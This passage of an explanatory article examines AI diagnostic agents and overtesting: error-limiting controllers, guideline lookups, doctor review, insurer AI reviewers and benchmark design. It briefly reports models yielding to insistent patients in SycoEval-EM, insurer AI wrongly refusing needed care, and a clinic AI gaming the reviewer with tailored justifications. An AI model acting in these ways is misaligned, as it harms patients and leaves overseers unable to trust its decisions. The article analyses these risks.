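### Limiting errors as well as costs

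Designers can also set a maximum error rate and look for the cheapest policy that stays within it. *Safe to Stop?* adds a separate controller to an agent that diagnoses abdominal pain. After each result, the controller estimates how likely the agent's current diagnosis is to be wrong. It then accepts the diagnosis, lets the agent order its next test, or refers the patient to a person. The target was an error rate of at most 25% among accepted diagnoses, with at least 70% of patients diagnosed automatically. Without the second condition, a controller could avoid errors by referring everyone.

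| | Agent decides when to stop | Controller decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per patient | 1.53 | 0.68 |
| Patients diagnosed automatically | 100% | 78.8% |
| Errors among those diagnoses | 30.8% | 16.9% |

The agent needed the help because its own signal that it was ready to stop was barely better than chance at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. Its error rate also rose with more testing, from 28.3% with only the patient's history to 34.3% after a full work-up. Good's theorem rules out such a rise for an ideal decision maker, but this agent was a small model that handled the extra results badly.

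The controller may have shifted some of the testing to doctors. It referred about a fifth of the patients, probably the harder cases, and a doctor might have ordered several tests for each of them. The results also depended on how the researchers split their development data, and the method met its targets in only six of 20 splits. The researchers had already seen the evaluation answers during earlier work, so they describe the findings as exploratory.

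### Checking orders against guidelines

Many unneeded scans break a published guideline, so software could check each order against the relevant one. The American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria cover more than 200 situations, but few doctors consult them. In *Evidence Is All You Need*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2024) had LLMs match a one-sentence description of a patient to one of these situations, and ordinary software then looked up the recommended scan. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, this method was at least 40% more accurate than asking the model to name a scan directly, and it reduced both unnecessary and missed imaging.

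The same researchers ran a randomized trial in which medical students and emergency medicine residents each chose a scan, or no scan, for 50 simulated patients, at about one a minute. They saw the system's recommendation for a random half of the patients. They chose correctly in 15.8% of cases without the recommendation and 25.0% with it, but the rates of unnecessary and missed imaging did not change detectably. The recommendations seem to have helped participants pick the right scan more than decide whether to scan at all, and only better decisions about whether to scan would reduce overtesting.

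The system's design may be part of the reason. For instance, the guideline on blood clots in the lung has four versions. It recommends no scan for a patient at low or intermediate risk with a negative D-dimer (a blood test for clotting), but recommends one for a patient at high risk. To keep the lookup simple, Yao and colleagues used one typical version of each guideline, which can remove the detail that determines whether a patient needs a scan. They also left out patients whose problems no guideline covered.

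Those models are now old, but the doctors in Bergamaschi and colleagues' 2026 study also followed a reference work more closely after seeing AI recommendations. Putting a guideline in a model's instructions is less reliable, since the models in the SycoEval-EM experiment had one and still often gave in to insistent patients. A separate check without access to the patient's pleading might be more reliable, though that experiment did not include one.

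### Do doctors filter out unneeded orders?

Requiring a doctor's approval reduces overtesting only if doctors reject unneeded orders more often than needed ones. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. In the trial by Yao and colleagues, showing participants the system's recommendation raised their agreement with it by only about 14 percentage points, so they did not simply accept whatever it suggested. However, the system recommended scans that fit the guidelines rather than adding unneeded ones.

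Doctors may also be poor at judging which advice to keep, since those in the NOHARM study often dropped valuable recommendations from their AI assistant. The mock jurors' verdicts give doctors another reason to approve a doubtful order.

A doctor who reviews an agent's orders may also fail to notice a missing test, because the list shows only the tests the agent included. A guideline check that runs only when someone places an order has the same limit. To find out whether approval is a real safeguard, researchers could give doctors draft orders for invented patients, with some unneeded tests added and some needed ones removed, and count how many of each the doctors correct when working at a realistic pace.

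### Insurers that refuse unneeded care

Insurers can refuse to pay for an unneeded test, whoever ordered it. They may be the only party with a reason to question a scan that the patient wants, the doctor approves and the clinic profits from. Medicare's WISeR pilot takes this approach, and companies use AI to review the requests.

Critics object that paying these companies a share of the savings rewards them for refusing needed care. The reviewer's objective then gives too little weight to missed disease, which is the opposite problem from an agent whose objective has no penalty for testing. Medicare responds that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. That helps only if the clinician has the time and independence to disagree with the software, and doctors who approve an agent's orders face the same difficulty.

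Wrongful refusals were a problem before the current AI tools. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 13% of the prior-authorization refusals it sampled from private Medicare plans were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Even a fairly accurate reviewer could produce a figure like that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 requests are unneeded, and that the reviewer refuses 80% of those and 5% of the needed ones. It refuses 240 unneeded requests and 35 needed ones, so about 13% of its refusals are wrong. If clinics' agents improved so that only 100 of every 1,000 requests were unneeded, the same reviewer would refuse 80 unneeded requests and 45 needed ones, and 36% of its refusals would be wrong. Review therefore works best where waste is common, and should be reduced as ordering improves.

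Insurers could sensibly limit refusals to services with clear guidelines, exempt clinics with good records and fine reviewers for refusals that patients overturn on appeal. But many patients never appeal, so the fines would miss many wrongful refusals. A clinic could also use its own AI to write whatever justification the insurer's system tends to accept, and the reviewer would then be judging the paperwork with little information about the patient.

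### Testing agents on healthy people

Most evaluations make overtesting look better than it is, because every patient in them has a disease to find. Suppose one agent tests both groups for the invented disease, and another tests only the group in which 2% are ill. Each group has 10,000 people, the test itself is harmless, and both agents treat everyone who tests positive.

| | Tests both groups | Tests only the 2% group |
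|---|---|---|
| Sick people found, out of 220 | 198 (90%) | 180 (82%) |
| Healthy people treated, out of 19,780 | 989 | 490 |
| Net gain in health | 991 units | 1,310 units |

A benchmark of only the 220 sick people would rank the first agent higher, even though its patients do worse overall. To avoid this, an evaluation needs to include healthy people and people with minor complaints, in roughly the proportions a clinic would see.

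The simulated tests also need to produce realistic false alarms. SDBench makes up results for missing tests to fit the true diagnosis, so an unneeded test will usually come back normal. In real life, a large panel of blood tests often flags something in a healthy person. Hospital records have a different gap, because they contain no results for tests that nobody ordered.

The simulation should continue after the false alarm, so that the agent has to decide whether to repeat the test, order a biopsy or stop. The agent may well make a mistake here. Wu and colleagues found that when models misdiagnosed chest pain despite having the whole record, they had often based the diagnosis on a single test value. An extra test gives such a model another result that could mislead it.

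Evaluators should also report missed disease and unneeded care separately. Cost per correct diagnosis is a bad substitute because an agent that guesses without ordering any tests would score zero, however many patients it misdiagnosed.
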